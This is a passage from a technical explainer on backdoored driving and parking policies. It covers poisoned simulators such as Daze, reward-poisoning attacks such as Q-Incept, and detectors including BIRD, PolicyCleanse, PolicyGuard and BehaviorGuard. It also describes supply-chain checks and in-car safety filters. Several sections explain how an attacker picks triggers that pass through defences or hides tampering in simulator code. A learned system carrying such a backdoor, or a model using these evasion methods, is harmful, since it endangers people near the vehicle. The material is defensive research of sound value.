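No published experiment appears to have poisoned a modular system and an end-to-end policy under equal conditions, so there is no direct evidence that either design is easier to poison. Equal conditions would be hard to define. An attacker might alter 100 lane images for one system and 100 recorded drives for the other, but a drive contains hundreds of images, along with actions and rewards. A more useful test for a developer would give the attacker the same position in both cases. The same recording company would supply both systems, alter the same share of its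 recordings and use the same cones as the trigger. The test would then count collisions with and without the cones, for poisoned and clean versions of both systems.

### Designs between the two

Many current systems keep some intermediate results while training the network for the final driving task. UniAD, the turning point in the survey by Guan and colleagues, combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network organised around the planning objective. InterFuser combines sensor data in an interpretable way and adds safety-oriented constraints. An inspector can examine these intermediate results, but how much they reveal depends on whether the car's decision is computed from them.

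The connection is clearest in an earlier design that *SparseDrive* (2024) describes. The network builds a cost map from its perception or prediction results, and hand-written rules select the candidate path with the lowest cost. Suppose a path through a parked car has a cost of 100 and a path into the empty bay has a cost of 3. A backdoor in the network can't make the rules select the first path unless it changes the map, for example by marking the parked car's position as free. An inspector could find that error by comparing the map with a separate lidar measurement. The drawback is that engineers have to write the rules by hand.

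PARA-Drive, by contrast, learns perception, prediction and planning in parallel and runs only the planning part in the car, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). An engineer could switch the other parts back on for an inspection, but correct bounding boxes from the perception part would not prove that the planner uses them. The planner could have learned to respond to a sticker through the shared image features while the perception part still drew correct boxes.

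ParkingWorld and REAP have a similar gap, because the actor receives the features used to predict the maps rather than the maps themselves. A poisoned actor could therefore reverse towards a wall that the network's own obstacle map shows correctly. An inspector who looked only at the map would miss the fault, but software can detect it by comparing the map, at every step, with the path the car is about to take.

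Placing a conventional controller after a learned planner makes this comparison easier, because the planner must output a path that other software can read. The controller can also reject paths that are too sharp or too fast for the car. But it can't detect that a smooth, slow path leads into a neighbouring car unless it has its own obstacle information, which is the argument for independent braking.

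### Auditing a planner through its own detections

An inspector can also test which objects influence the plan. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, developed a method for this that needs no retraining. It works on planners that keep a separate internal entry for each detected object:

1. The method removes one object's entry and measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the scene gives an influence between 0 and 1.
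2. It uses the object's position, speed and type to calculate how plausible it is that the object should affect the car, also between 0 and 1. An object in the car's path or on course for a collision scores high, and a stationary object far from the path scores near 0.
3. It multiplies the influence by one minus the plausibility. A further factor raises the score if the influence varies a lot between different weather or roads.
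4. It sets the score to 0 for any object whose plausibility is above a threshold, so that it never flags a genuine hazard.

Suppose that removing a cone on the pavement moves the path by 1.8 m, more than removing any other object does. The cone's influence is then 1. If its plausibility is 0.05, its score is 1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.95 before the further factor is applied. Removing the car in front moves the path by 1.5 m, but the car's plausibility of 0.9 protects it, so it scores 0. The inspector would then investigate why the planner's path depends so heavily on a cone that the vehicle will never hit.

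In a test where Guo and colleagues knew which objects were irrelevant, the method scored 0.92 on a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The next-best method that needs no training scored 0.50. They also applied the first method to the SparseDrive planner on real recordings. Overall, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in individual scenes the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as far as a real hazard did. SparseDrive was not deliberately poisoned, so an irrelevant object can gain high influence by accident during training. To be detected this way, a backdoor would have to stand out from these accidental cases.

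Guo and colleagues designed the audit for accidental dependencies and did not test it on backdoors. It should work best on a trigger that the network detects as an object and that should not affect the car, like the cone. A sticker on a wall may never get its own entry, so there would be nothing to remove. The audit would probably protect two cars passing close on either side as genuine hazards, even if the planner had learned to swerve at them. The plausibility calculation also relies on the network's own detections, so a poisoned perception component could supply a false position or omit the object.

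### When a poisoned network produces an innocent picture

An inspector can view BadDreamer's intermediate output, a false forecast of a clear road, but it looks normal because Shuai and colleagues used real, unaltered frames as the training target. The poisoned model's image quality and its planning error in normal traffic also stayed close to those of a clean model, so neither measure would reveal the poisoning.

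The forecast and the planned path agree, so comparing them does not reveal the poisoning here, though it would expose a poisoned parking actor. The inspector needs information from outside the poisoned model. The camera frames just before the forecast show an oncoming rider, and a separately trained model could detect that the rider is still close when the forecast begins. The system could also compare each forecast with the camera images that arrive a moment later, though by then the car may have little time left to stop.

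A separate detector helps only if the attacker hasn't poisoned it too. If both models learned from the same altered recordings, or started from the same pretrained image network, they could miss the same rider. A modular system also has this weakness when its supposedly independent modules come from one supplier. For either design, a distance sensor that involves no learning, such as an ultrasonic parking sensor, is a better reference for nearby obstacles than another neural network.

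## Testing a trained policy for planted behaviour

An assessor who receives a finished parking policy can start with the test drives that any parking system has to pass. These add no cost, but they rarely reveal a backdoor. Detection methods made for reinforcement learning agents need a few hours of computing and some clean recordings. A second simulator costs more, and closed-track trials probably cost the most per attempt.

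### What ordinary test drives can find

Suppose that a trigger turns up by chance in 1 of 100,000 test episodes, and that the policy obeys it 90% of the time. The chance that one episode shows the planted behaviour is then 0.9 / 100,000, or 0.000009, and the chance that n episodes all miss it is

(1 − 0.000009)ⁿ

The chance of never seeing the behaviour in 10,000 episodes is about 91%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the assessor needs about 333,000 episodes. At 30 seconds per episode, a real car would have to park continuously for 116 days.

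A simulator can run that many episodes much faster, but the assessor also has to recognise the behaviour. ParkingWorld collided in 4% of its simulated trials. At that rate, 333,000 episodes would contain about 13,300 ordinary collisions and, on average, three episodes in which the policy responded to the trigger. A test that only counts collisions could not distinguish the triggered episodes from the ordinary collisions.

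Common triggers are easier to find. Two cars pass a vehicle simultaneously in about one of every 770 passing events, so if a policy always swerves when this happens, a test with 2,300 passing events has a 95% chance of showing the swerve at least once. The four-vase trigger in SleeperNets never occurs by chance, so ordinary episodes will not reveal it, however many are run.

If 10,000 test episodes contain no failures, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 in conditions like those of the test. But an attacker can change those conditions by putting a sticker on the wall, and the test gives no estimate of the failure rate with the sticker there.

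### Searching for a trigger that lowers the return

Instead of waiting for a trigger, the assessor can search for one. The usual assumption is that the planted behaviour makes the policy perform worse, so the search looks for cues that lower its return. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, describe a method from 2023 called BIRD, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy. In outline, such a search works as follows:

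1. It adds a candidate pattern to the policy's observations and estimates how much the pattern lowers the expected return.
2. It adjusts the pattern to lower the return further.
3. If the return drops abnormally, it treats the pattern as the trigger.
4. It continues training the policy with the pattern in view until the policy behaves normally.

Guo and Huang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that BIRD needs the agent's value network. For a policy like ParkingWorld's, this would be the critic, which a supplier might not deliver because the car needs only the actor.

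BIRD also depends on the attack making the agent's rewards look abnormal. Yu and colleagues measured recovery on a scale where 0 is the poisoned agent's performance with the trigger and 1 is clean performance. Recovery averaged 0.88 against ordinary attacks, but only 0.64 against an attack with limited rewards like Q-Incept. Q-Incept makes the target action look about as valuable as normal driving, so a value network trained on the altered records may show no drop in value.

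A successful search doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the policy, because clean networks have weaknesses too, such as the one Buddareddygari and colleagues exploited. The developer should fix the weakness either way, but would look for an attacker only if the policy had a backdoor.

When the trigger is a movement, there is no fixed pattern to reconstruct. Guo, Li and colleagues, in *PolicyCleanse* (ICCV, 2023), therefore train a second agent to find the movement. They used two-player games in which simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" compete, with backdoors of the BACKDOORL type. The suspect policy stays fixed while the searching agent learns by PPO:

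1. The searcher moves freely for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. On each step it receives the negative of the suspect's reward.
2. It then stands still for 50 steps and watches, because a backdoored agent may take a while to fail.
3. If the humanoid falls over, or the ant's total reward is abnormally low, the searcher receives a large reward and its moves become a candidate trigger.
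4. The assessor repeats the search from other starting conditions, since a trigger may work from some and not from others.

The method correctly identified every agent in tests with 50 poisoned and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. The moves it found did not always match the real trigger, but they had a similar effect. To remove the backdoor, Guo and colleagues replace the suspect agent's bad actions in these episodes with better ones, then train the agent to imitate the corrected episodes mixed with normal ones.

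The number of searches an assessor would need is less clear. In one experiment, searching from three starting conditions was enough to catch every poisoned agent. In another, the success rate per starting condition was as low as 11.6% for ant agents. At that rate, three independent searches would have only a 31% chance of detecting a poisoned agent, and a 95% chance would take 25 searches. The low rate may come from weaker versions of the attack, which were harder to detect.

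In a car park, the searcher would drive a neighbouring car and try to make the parking car fail. The searcher would soon learn to ram the parking car, so the assessor would have to forbid contact. The assessor should also replay each candidate manoeuvre against a policy from another source, because a manoeuvre that makes both policies crash isn't evidence of a backdoor.

The search also needs the suspect policy to respond to inputs close to the trigger. Guo and Huang built backdoors as an if-statement that hands control to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a triggered step gets a higher alarm score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In their tests, PolicyCleanse scored 0.72 on ordinary backdoors and 0.50 on the if-statement backdoors, probably because a nearly correct trigger has no effect, so the search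 gets no signal that it is getting closer. The exact pixel switch in InfrectroRL could cause the same problem.

### Filtering the trigger out of the observation

The assessor can also leave the trigger unidentified and try to remove it before the policy receives the observation. Bharti and colleagues proposed this in 2022. Their method learns which combinations of sensor readings occur in clean data and projects every new observation onto them. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to radio networks, gives the projection and an alarm score as

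ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖

Here s is the observation, μ is the average clean observation, and the columns of U are the main directions in which clean observations vary. The policy receives ŝ instead of s, and the system raises an alarm if ρ exceeds a threshold.

If a car's two rear distance sensors always gave equal readings in the clean data, with an average of 2 m, the subspace is the line of equal readings. When a trigger changes the readings from (2, 2) to (3, 1), the projection averages them back to (2, 2), and ρ is 1.4. This removes the trigger, and the nonzero ρ can set off the alarm. But when a trigger changes the readings to (3, 3), which is also on the line, the projection doesn't change them and ρ is 0.

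The filter can also remove real objects from the readings. If a child steps behind the right-hand corner of the car and the readings become (3, 1), the policy still receives (2, 2). The alarm would need to stop the car, because the car could hit the child if it kept driving on the filtered readings.

In Atari games, Yu and colleagues found that projection removed most of the trigger's effect but also did a lot of damage to normal play:

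| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Seaquest, no trigger | Seaquest, trigger | Time, including 1,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445.3 | 33.1 | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 14 minutes |
| BIRD | 478.2 | 404.0 | 1,684.1 | 1,630.8 | 1.3 hours |
| Projection | 212.2 | 220.7 | 901.5 | 825.1 | 2.2 hours |

The projected policy kept about half of its normal score. In the timing test the projection learned from only 10 episodes, compared with 1,000 for BIRD, so more clean data might have reduced the damage.

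In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) run the suspect policy in a clean environment and use about 50,000 recorded steps to train a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. When the policy is in use, the defence compares each new state with the prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the policy receives the prediction instead.

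For example, a car reversing at 0.8 m/s towards a wall 3 m away should be 2.92 m from it after a tenth of a second. If the sensor reports 1.5 m, the policy receives 2.92 m instead.

A small error in the predicted state can still change the policy's action, so Chen and colleagues also train the predictor to produce states in which the policy acts as it would in the real one. They tested this on continuous-control tasks:

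| Defence | Performance kept, trigger on one step | Performance kept, trigger on two steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 4.7% |
| Predictor trained on states only | 86.6% | 15.0% |
| Predictor trained on states and actions | 101.7% | 95.5% |

Two steps last only a fifth of a second for a parking controller, whereas a sticker that stays in view for five seconds would last 50 steps. During that time, the car would drive on its own predictions while their errors added up. If a pedestrian appeared suddenly, the defence might replace the real view with a predicted empty one. The defence would probably miss a trigger made of ordinary traffic, because each new position of the other cars follows naturally from the last.

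None of these papers reports a test on a driving policy, but *Recover Triggered States* and *PolicyCleanse* used continuous control, which is closer to steering than an Atari game is. Yu and colleagues also ran BIRD on the two-player body games. In one game, BIRD raised a triggered agent's winning rate from 18.3% to 43.6%, compared with 48.7% without the trigger.

### Triggers designed to evade the defence

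An attacker who knows which filter the assessor uses can choose a trigger that passes through it, as Rathbun and colleagues pointed out in the Q-Incept paper (ICML 2025). BIRD and projection are claimed to work against any attack because they deal with the trigger directly, but this means their success depends on what the trigger looks like. Q-Incept and many other attacks work with almost any trigger, so the attacker can pick one that the defence handles badly. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated this against projection in the Atari game Q\*bert.

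As the sensor example shows, projection removes a trigger completely only if every part of it lies outside the clean subspace, and the attacker can choose one that lies inside. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reports the same weakness in Breakout, where projection removed a simple trigger but missed one that resembled normal game images. In *TooBadRL* (2025), optimised triggers lost less than 6% of their effect after projection, in tests that included the continuous-control tasks Hopper and BipedalWalker.

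These defences also need clean data. If the assessor collects it in the poisoned simulator that introduced the backdoor, the data used to define normal readings will include the trigger. For example, a trigger that shifts one combination of readings by 10 units on 1% of steps adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or 0.99, in that direction. If the subspace keeps every direction with a variance above 0.5, it will keep the trigger too, and the projection will pass it on to the policy.

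In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues conclude that no existing defence applies directly to Daze, partly because the attacker controls the environment that should supply the clean data. Recordings from a real car could provide a baseline that the simulator's author did not alter, but the assessor would need enough of them, from places where nobody had put the trigger.

### Detectors published in 2026

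Two detectors from 2026 look for unusual behaviour instead of a particular trigger, which makes them harder to evade with a well-chosen pattern. *PolicyGuard* fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy in a clean environment. This statistical model gives an uncertainty with every prediction, which is higher for cases unlike its data. Because the episode is still unfinished during use, the detector joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded episodes. It then averages the uncertainty over these combinations, leaving out the highest and lowest values, and raises an alarm if the result is high.

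Guo and Huang report an average AUROC of about 0.86 for the detector over seven games, including four two-player body games. The detector also worked on their if-statement backdoors. Against Q-Incept in Pong, it caught 75% of triggered steps and raised a false alarm on 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a parking controller that takes ten steps a second would get about one false alarm a second. In a test of a million steps with 100 triggered ones, the assessor would have to find 75 true alarms among roughly 100,000 false ones.

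*BehaviorGuard* compares the policy's action probabilities with their usual values. For each action k, p is the present probability, μ its clean average and σ its clean standard deviation:

drift = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Suppose that a simplified parking policy normally gives accelerating a probability of 0.10, braking 0.30 and steering slowly 0.60, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. Three steps might then score as follows:

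| Situation | Accelerate | Brake | Steer slowly | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal step | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Trigger in view | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 146 |
| Child behind the car | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 39 |

The trigger stands out, but so does a correct emergency stop, because the averages don't depend on what is around the car. The formula also needs a probability for each action, so it suits CoPark's 91 actions better than ParkingWorld's continuous steering.

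Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.90 in Atari games and nearly full recovery from several attacks, including the one with limited rewards. However, the repair would be dangerous in a car. After five flagged steps in a row, the defence replaces about half of the policy's actions with the most common clean action for that step number, regardless of where the agent is. A car reversing at 0.8 m/s would travel 40 cm before the first correction, and the replacement action might come from parking attempts in which the car was in a different position.

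Neither detector solves the problem of a poisoned simulator. Guo and Huang assume a clean test environment, and Yu and colleagues list the need for clean baselines as a limitation. Neither paper tests Daze or a driving policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte-Carlo planning, which tries out many possible continuations. According to Guo and Huang, it also relies on a clean environment.

There is also little evidence on attackers who adapt to a detector. Guo and Huang tried, in two games, to train a backdoor that their detector would miss. The agent did not learn it until they poisoned more than 40% of the data, and it then played noticeably worse. Yu and colleagues left such attackers to future work. In the appendix to their 2022 preprint *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to such attackers, but argue that evading it makes the attack weaker and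 easier to notice.

### Comparing the policy's actions with and without a cue

An assessor can avoid the need for clean data from the original simulator by running the policy in a second one. The second simulator has to come from different developers and use different code and scene files, or it could contain the same tampering. Moving the policy there doesn't reveal a backdoor by itself, because the trigger may be missing from the new scenes. The assessor has to add possible triggers and measure how the policy reacts:

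1. Let the policy park normally from several starting positions, and save the car's position at every step.
2. At each saved position, render the scene twice, once as it was and once with a single change, such as a sticker on the wall.
3. Give both versions to the policy and record both actions. If the policy has a memory, give it both complete sequences of images.
4. Flag any large change of action that the added object doesn't justify. A pedestrian should change the speed, but a sticker should not.
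5. Let the policy drive through the flagged scenes, then repeat the most worrying ones with real objects on a closed track.

The assessor should render both versions from the same position. If the policy drove two separate attempts, a small early difference would put the car in different places, and that alone would make the later actions differ. The assessor should also use the policy's mean action instead of a random sample, because random sampling can make the actions differ too.

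A log of an invented backdoor, with negative speeds for reversing, might look like this:

| Step | Distance to the wall | Speed command, no sticker | Speed command, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1.20 m | −0.40 m/s | −0.40 m/s |
| 42 | 1.16 m | −0.38 m/s | −0.39 m/s |
| 43 | 1.12 m | −0.36 m/s | −1.50 m/s |
| 44 | 1.09 m | −0.34 m/s | −1.50 m/s |
| 45 | 1.05 m | −0.32 m/s | −0.33 m/s |

The command jumps within one step when the sticker comes fully into view at step 43 and returns to normal when it leaves at step 45. The speeds recorded from Daze's Intersection robot changed in a similar way. Most attacks in the research teach one fixed target action, so the assessor should show the same sticker from other positions. If the policy commands full speed each time, a backdoor is more likely than an ordinary recognition error, whose effect would probably vary with the scene.

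Running the policy in the original simulator can also give a clue to planted behaviour. Daze shows its trigger on about 1% of steps, so a 60-step parking attempt has a 45% chance of containing at least one trigger. When the policy responds to the trigger as trained, the simulator skips the command, so the log shows a full-speed command but no movement by the car. An attacker could prevent this by switching off the trigger outside training, if the simulator can detect whether a run is for training.

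The number of possible cues limits what the comparison can cover. With 50 objects, 20 places to put them and 20 starting positions, the assessor has to check 20,000 parking attempts, which is manageable in simulation. Testing every pair of different objects in different places takes more than 9 million attempts. The two cones that Han and colleagues used were such a pair. The number of possible movements grows in the same way. If a neighbouring car can pull out at 10 different times, at 10 speeds and to 10 stopping points, there are 1,000 combinations for one car and a million for two.

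The assessor may not need to reproduce the trigger exactly, since the policy with the two-car trigger also responded at speeds its attackers had not intended. An attacker who wants a real sticker to work also has to train the policy to recognise it at different distances and angles, which makes the backdoor easier to set off with a coarse set of tests.

The timing of the cue also matters, as it did for Kalra and colleagues' red square. The assessor should present cues when a wrong action would be easy to notice, such as when the car is halfway into the bay with a wall behind it.

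Once an assessor suspects a particular cue, testing it on a closed track takes only a few trials. If the policy responds to a physical sticker 80% of the time, two attempts give a 96% chance of seeing the response at least once. If it responds only half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance. The assessor should also run the same number of attempts without the sticker, in the same bay and light, to check that the sticker is the cause. A soft dummy wall and a speed limiter would prevent damage to the car if the planted behaviour appears.

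A policy that passes has not reacted abnormally to the cues tested, at the places and times tested. The assessor can't convert this into a probability that the policy is clean, because an attacker may have chosen a cue that nobody would think to test.

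## Protecting the training and limiting what a poisoned policy can do

Tests on a finished policy can miss a backdoor, so a project also needs safeguards around the training to keep one out, and a check inside the car to limit the damage if one gets in anyway. The check works much better at parking speed than on the road.

### Simulator code

No published experiment appears to have tested code signing, code review, dataset records or separate suppliers against a poisoned driving policy. The case for these measures is based on how the known attacks work.

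A project should start by fixing exactly which software it uses. A digital signature lets the developer confirm that a downloaded simulator or library is the file its author released. Together with fixed version numbers, this check prevents a stranger from substituting another file, such as a copy with a tampered rollout buffer. It doesn't protect against a malicious author, who can sign a poisoned simulator like any other release.

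To catch a malicious author, somebody has to read the code. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators for this reason, though they warn that code analysis is "not infallible". Daze leaves the simulator's physics and lighting alone, so a reviewer who reads only those parts will find nothing. The published version is a short wrapper between the incoming action and the physics. A reviewer should look for:

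- code that replaces an incoming action with another one
- code that returns a state without running the physics
- a stored variable that affects both the images and the handling of the next action

Unpoisoned simulators also alter images and actions to help the policy cope with a noisy real world, a technique called *domain randomisation*. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their real depth camera return zeros for whole sections of the image. Reproducing this fault in some simulated images looks like a sensible training aid, and an attacker could hide a trigger among those images. The developer can remove much of this cover by switching off the supplier's randomisation and writing their own. There is then no good reason for the supplier's code to alter an action.

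### Replaying actions in a reference simulator

The developer can also test the simulator's behaviour without reading its code, by sending the same actions to a second simulator:

1. Place the car in the same position in both simulators, with randomisation off.
2. Send both the same action for one time step.
3. Compare the car's new position and heading.
4. Move the reference car to the position that the suspect simulator returned, and repeat.

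Step 4 keeps small differences in the physics from adding up. At parking speed, the reference can be the single-track model from the earlier worked example, which has only three equations and which the developer can write in an afternoon.

Daze as published would probably fail this test quickly. Once a trigger has appeared, the simulator either drives at random or skips the command, so the motion no longer matches the command. With the trigger on 1% of steps, the chance that 1,000 steps contain no trigger is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With the trigger on 0.25% of steps, the chance is 8%.

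A tampered simulator could behave normally until training begins, so the developer should also replay stretches of the real training log. The comparison would also catch the slipping tyres from the nose-first parking example. It would not detect poisoned recordings, or a tampered scene whose images are wrong but whose physics is right. Collisions need separate treatment, because two untampered simulators can give different results for how a car bounces off a wall.

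### Why computing the reward in-house is not enough

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all need access to rewards, so a developer can stop them by computing the reward in its own code. Rewards are also easy to check because each is a single number that the developer can usually recompute exactly.

But in-house code still calculates the reward from the state that the simulator returns. The Intersection robot's reward code, for example, gave 200 for reaching the far side, −100 for a collision, and −5 for every step inside the crossing before the other robot had passed. The foam trigger might appear when the robot correctly waits, with both wheels at 0. The target action is 1 on both wheels, so the distance is 1, and Daze's factor of 8 makes the simulator drive at random for eight steps. If those steps take the robot into the crossing and keep it there, the reward code can deduct up to 40. The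 deductions are correct for where the robot was, but the training program attributes them to the decision to wait instead of the simulator's random driving.

Protection against Daze therefore requires a comparison of commands with movements, in addition to a trusted reward.

### Dataset records and separate suppliers

A *hash* is the equivalent of a signature for recorded data. It is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The developer should compute the hash as early as possible, ideally in the recording car, and then log every company that receives the file, what it changed and with which tool. Labelling firms can deliver labels in separate files, so they have no reason to change the images.

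With such records, the developer would notice the delivery rider that Shuai and colleagues inserted into video clips, or the red square that Kalra and colleagues added to images, as long as the fingerprint was made before the edit. The developer would not notice scenes that an attacker stages in front of the camera, such as the billboards in *Bait and Switch* or two drivers whom a recording company could hire to pass its car on both sides.

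The records also help once the developer suspects poisoning, because without them it would have to discard all the recordings. If five companies supplied recordings, the developer can train five more policies, each without one company's data, and test them all with the suspected cue. If only the policy trained without company C's recordings drives normally, the developer has reason to examine that company's files more closely.

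Separating suppliers means that no company provides both a component and the means of checking it. The training simulator and the reference simulator should come from different suppliers, as should the camera images and the obstacle map, and the policy and the brake that can override it. Separation doesn't prevent Daze, which needs only the training simulator, but it leaves the developer with at least one independent source to compare with the poisoned one.

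### Logging steps that do not match the command

During training, the developer's own program can compare every command with the movement that followed. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 m/s in reverse, which should move the car back 8 cm in a tenth of a second. If the simulator drives the car forward at 0.5 m/s instead, the car ends up 13 cm from where it should be. If the policy responds to the trigger by commanding 1.5 m/s in reverse and the simulator skips the step, the error is 15 cm. A motion model accurate to 1 cm would let the program flag both errors.

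The developer can then leave the flagged steps out of training, so the policy should have little data from which to learn the planted behaviour. This is simple with soft actor-critic, which learns from separate stored steps. PPO adds up rewards along an episode, so the program would have to cut the episode where the mismatch begins. Steps where the car hits something must stay in, or the policy would never learn to avoid walls.

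If the developer adds random disturbances to the actions, many untampered steps will also fail the comparison. But these disturbances don't depend on the action the policy chose, whereas under Daze, random driving follows every action except those close to the target. The developer can therefore group the mismatches by the action that preceded them. If random driving follows braking, steering left and steering right, but never full speed in reverse, the developer should investigate.

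Rathbun and colleagues think that detecting such links will take new techniques and that keeping false alarms low will be difficult. They also expect the volume of data to be an obstacle, since a project may run hundreds or thousands of copies of the simulator at once. Volume is less of a problem for this check, which takes only a few multiplications per step. Timing matters more, because the clearest evidence is in the early part of the log. As the policy learns to obey, the simulator punishes it less often, so the random driving becomes rarer.

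The method suits simulators that report the car's position. A learned world model may represent the state only as an internal code, which leaves no position to compare.

### Training across several environments

If a developer doubts any one environment, training in several looks like an obvious answer. In 2023, Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a defence of this kind. The agent trains in environments that the program picks at random, each with different transition dynamics. The defence then averages the action values from all of them, weighted by how often each environment came up:

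Q_w(s, a) = Σ μᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where μᵢ is the probability of environment i. The agent takes the action with the highest average.

To detect poisoning, the defence compares how much rewards vary between environments with how much they should vary. It raises an alarm if the observed variance divided by the expected variance exceeds a threshold. The following invented rewards come from five environments in which the expected rewards are 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10:

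| Case | Observed rewards | Variance | Ratio to expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One environment poisoned | 10, 10, 11, 9, 20 | 20.5 | 41 |
| All environments poisoned equally | 20, 20, 21, 19, 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

Because of the case in the last row, Bouhaddi and Adi have to assume that the attacker can't poison all rewards in all environments. Their defence also requires the expected rewards in advance. A developer who has these could compare them directly with the observed rewards, which would catch the last case too.

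Averaging values across environments offers limited protection against a large false value. Suppose that one of five environments is poisoned. Accelerating has a value of −10 in the other four, and braking has a value of 8 in all five. If accelerating has a value of 30 in the poisoned environment, its average is (4 × −10 + 30) / 5 = −2, and the agent brakes. If the poisoned value is 100, the average is 12, and the agent accelerates. The median would be −10 in both cases. Bouhaddi and Adi limit how much the attacker can add to each reward, but small additions can accumulate in the value over many steps.

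They claim provable guarantees and experimental results, but their paper contains no theorem, proof or experiment, and in the conclusion they leave the experiments to future work. An assessor should treat the method as an untested idea.

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models defence as a game of T rounds against an attacker who adapts, and gives a guarantee for one of its algorithms. The algorithm keeps adjusting a parameter of the defence, and its total shortfall compared with always using the best value of that parameter grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The guarantee offers little protection if even the best value fails against the attack.

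Both papers deal only with poisoned rewards. Training one policy in several simulators might do little against Daze. If one of five simulators shows the trigger on 1% of its steps, the trigger appears on 0.2% of all steps, and nothing in the other four contradicts what the policy learns from it. Daze still worked well in Hopper at a similar rate.

Training a separate policy in each simulator should work better. When the trigger appears, one policy would accelerate and the other four would brake, so the car would brake if it followed the majority. The developer would have to pay for five training runs and install a computer in the car that can run five networks. Nobody appears to have tested this against a simulator backdoor.

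### An independent check in the car

If a poisoned policy reaches the car, software outside the policy can still refuse its commands. Engineers call this a *safety filter*. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual design. A monitor calculates a safety margin Δ(s, a) for the policy's proposed action, and the filter applies a simple rule:

action sent to the car = the policy's action if Δ(s, a) > Δ_min, otherwise the fallback action

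A parking car has a simple fallback, which is to brake. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the car's path, minus the distance the car needs to stop. For a speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration b, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2b

With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 5 m/s², a firm stop on dry ground, the results are:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Stopping distance | Time to stop |
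|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.42 m | 0.19 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 s |
| 10 km/h | 0.83 m | 0.77 m | 1.6 m | 0.9 s |
| 30 km/h | 2.50 m | 6.94 m | 9.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 4.17 m | 19.29 m | 23.5 m | 3.1 s |

A fixed rule such as "stay 0.6 m from everything" would make parking impossible, because the car has to stop much closer than that to walls and other cars. The filter should instead lower the permitted speed as the gap closes. Solving the formula for v gives

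v_max = b(√(t² + 2d / b) − t)

The car may drive at up to 2.0 m/s with 1 m of free space, 0.8 m/s with 30 cm and 0.3 m/s with 10 cm. In the earlier invented log, a sticker made the policy command 1.5 m/s in reverse at 1.12 m from a wall. The filter would allow this at first, since the car needs only 0.68 m to stop. It would then slow the car as it approached and bring it to a stop before the wall.

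The filter needs the steering angle as well as the speed. When a car reverses with its wheels turned, its front swings outwards, so the filter has to check the whole area the car's body will cover. It can also reject steering that changes faster than a parking manoeuvre requires.

### Evidence from recent safety filters

A filter's main advantage against poisoning is that it works without information about the trigger. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) builds on a theorem that a system with a valid monitor, a suitable fallback and a certified starting situation stays safe whatever the policy proposes, even if the policy is poisoned. The guarantee doesn't apply if the monitor misses an obstacle, because the monitor is then not valid.

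The same paper describes making the filter more cautious when a separate score of the policy's trustworthiness in the current situation falls. A backdoor may not lower such a score, because a poisoned network can assign high confidence to its target action. The more cautious filters never leave less margin than the basic one, so if the score is misleading, the car should lose only the extra caution.

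*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) adds a filter to finished policies for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Over 54 simulated episodes and 27,000 steps, the policy and filter together took about 2 ms per step on an ordinary processor. That is less than 1% of the 0.3 s delay in the example above, although a car's own computer might be slower. A filter that reacts on time can still have no safe action left. In one of the paper's example traces, the filter switches to emergency braking, and the paper cautions that this does not imply that the fallback preserves safety.

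*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several monitors designed for driving. One kind compares an end-to-end planner's path with the predicted movements of other road users and switches to a fallback controller if they conflict. The paper's own monitor is for models that generate a text description of a manoeuvre before driving it, and it checks whether the path matches the description. It would catch a poisoned model that generates a description of stopping and then accelerates, but would miss one that has also been trained to generate a harmless reason for accelerating.

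According to Guan and colleagues, the safety evidence for end-to-end driving still comes mostly from benchmarks, and formal proofs for such large networks are much less developed. They expect practical systems to need runtime limits, which engineers can add without giving up end-to-end learning. None of these filters has been tested on a policy with a known backdoor. Such a test would be fairly easy to run in simulation, since several poisoned policies already exist.

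### Why the check works less well on the road

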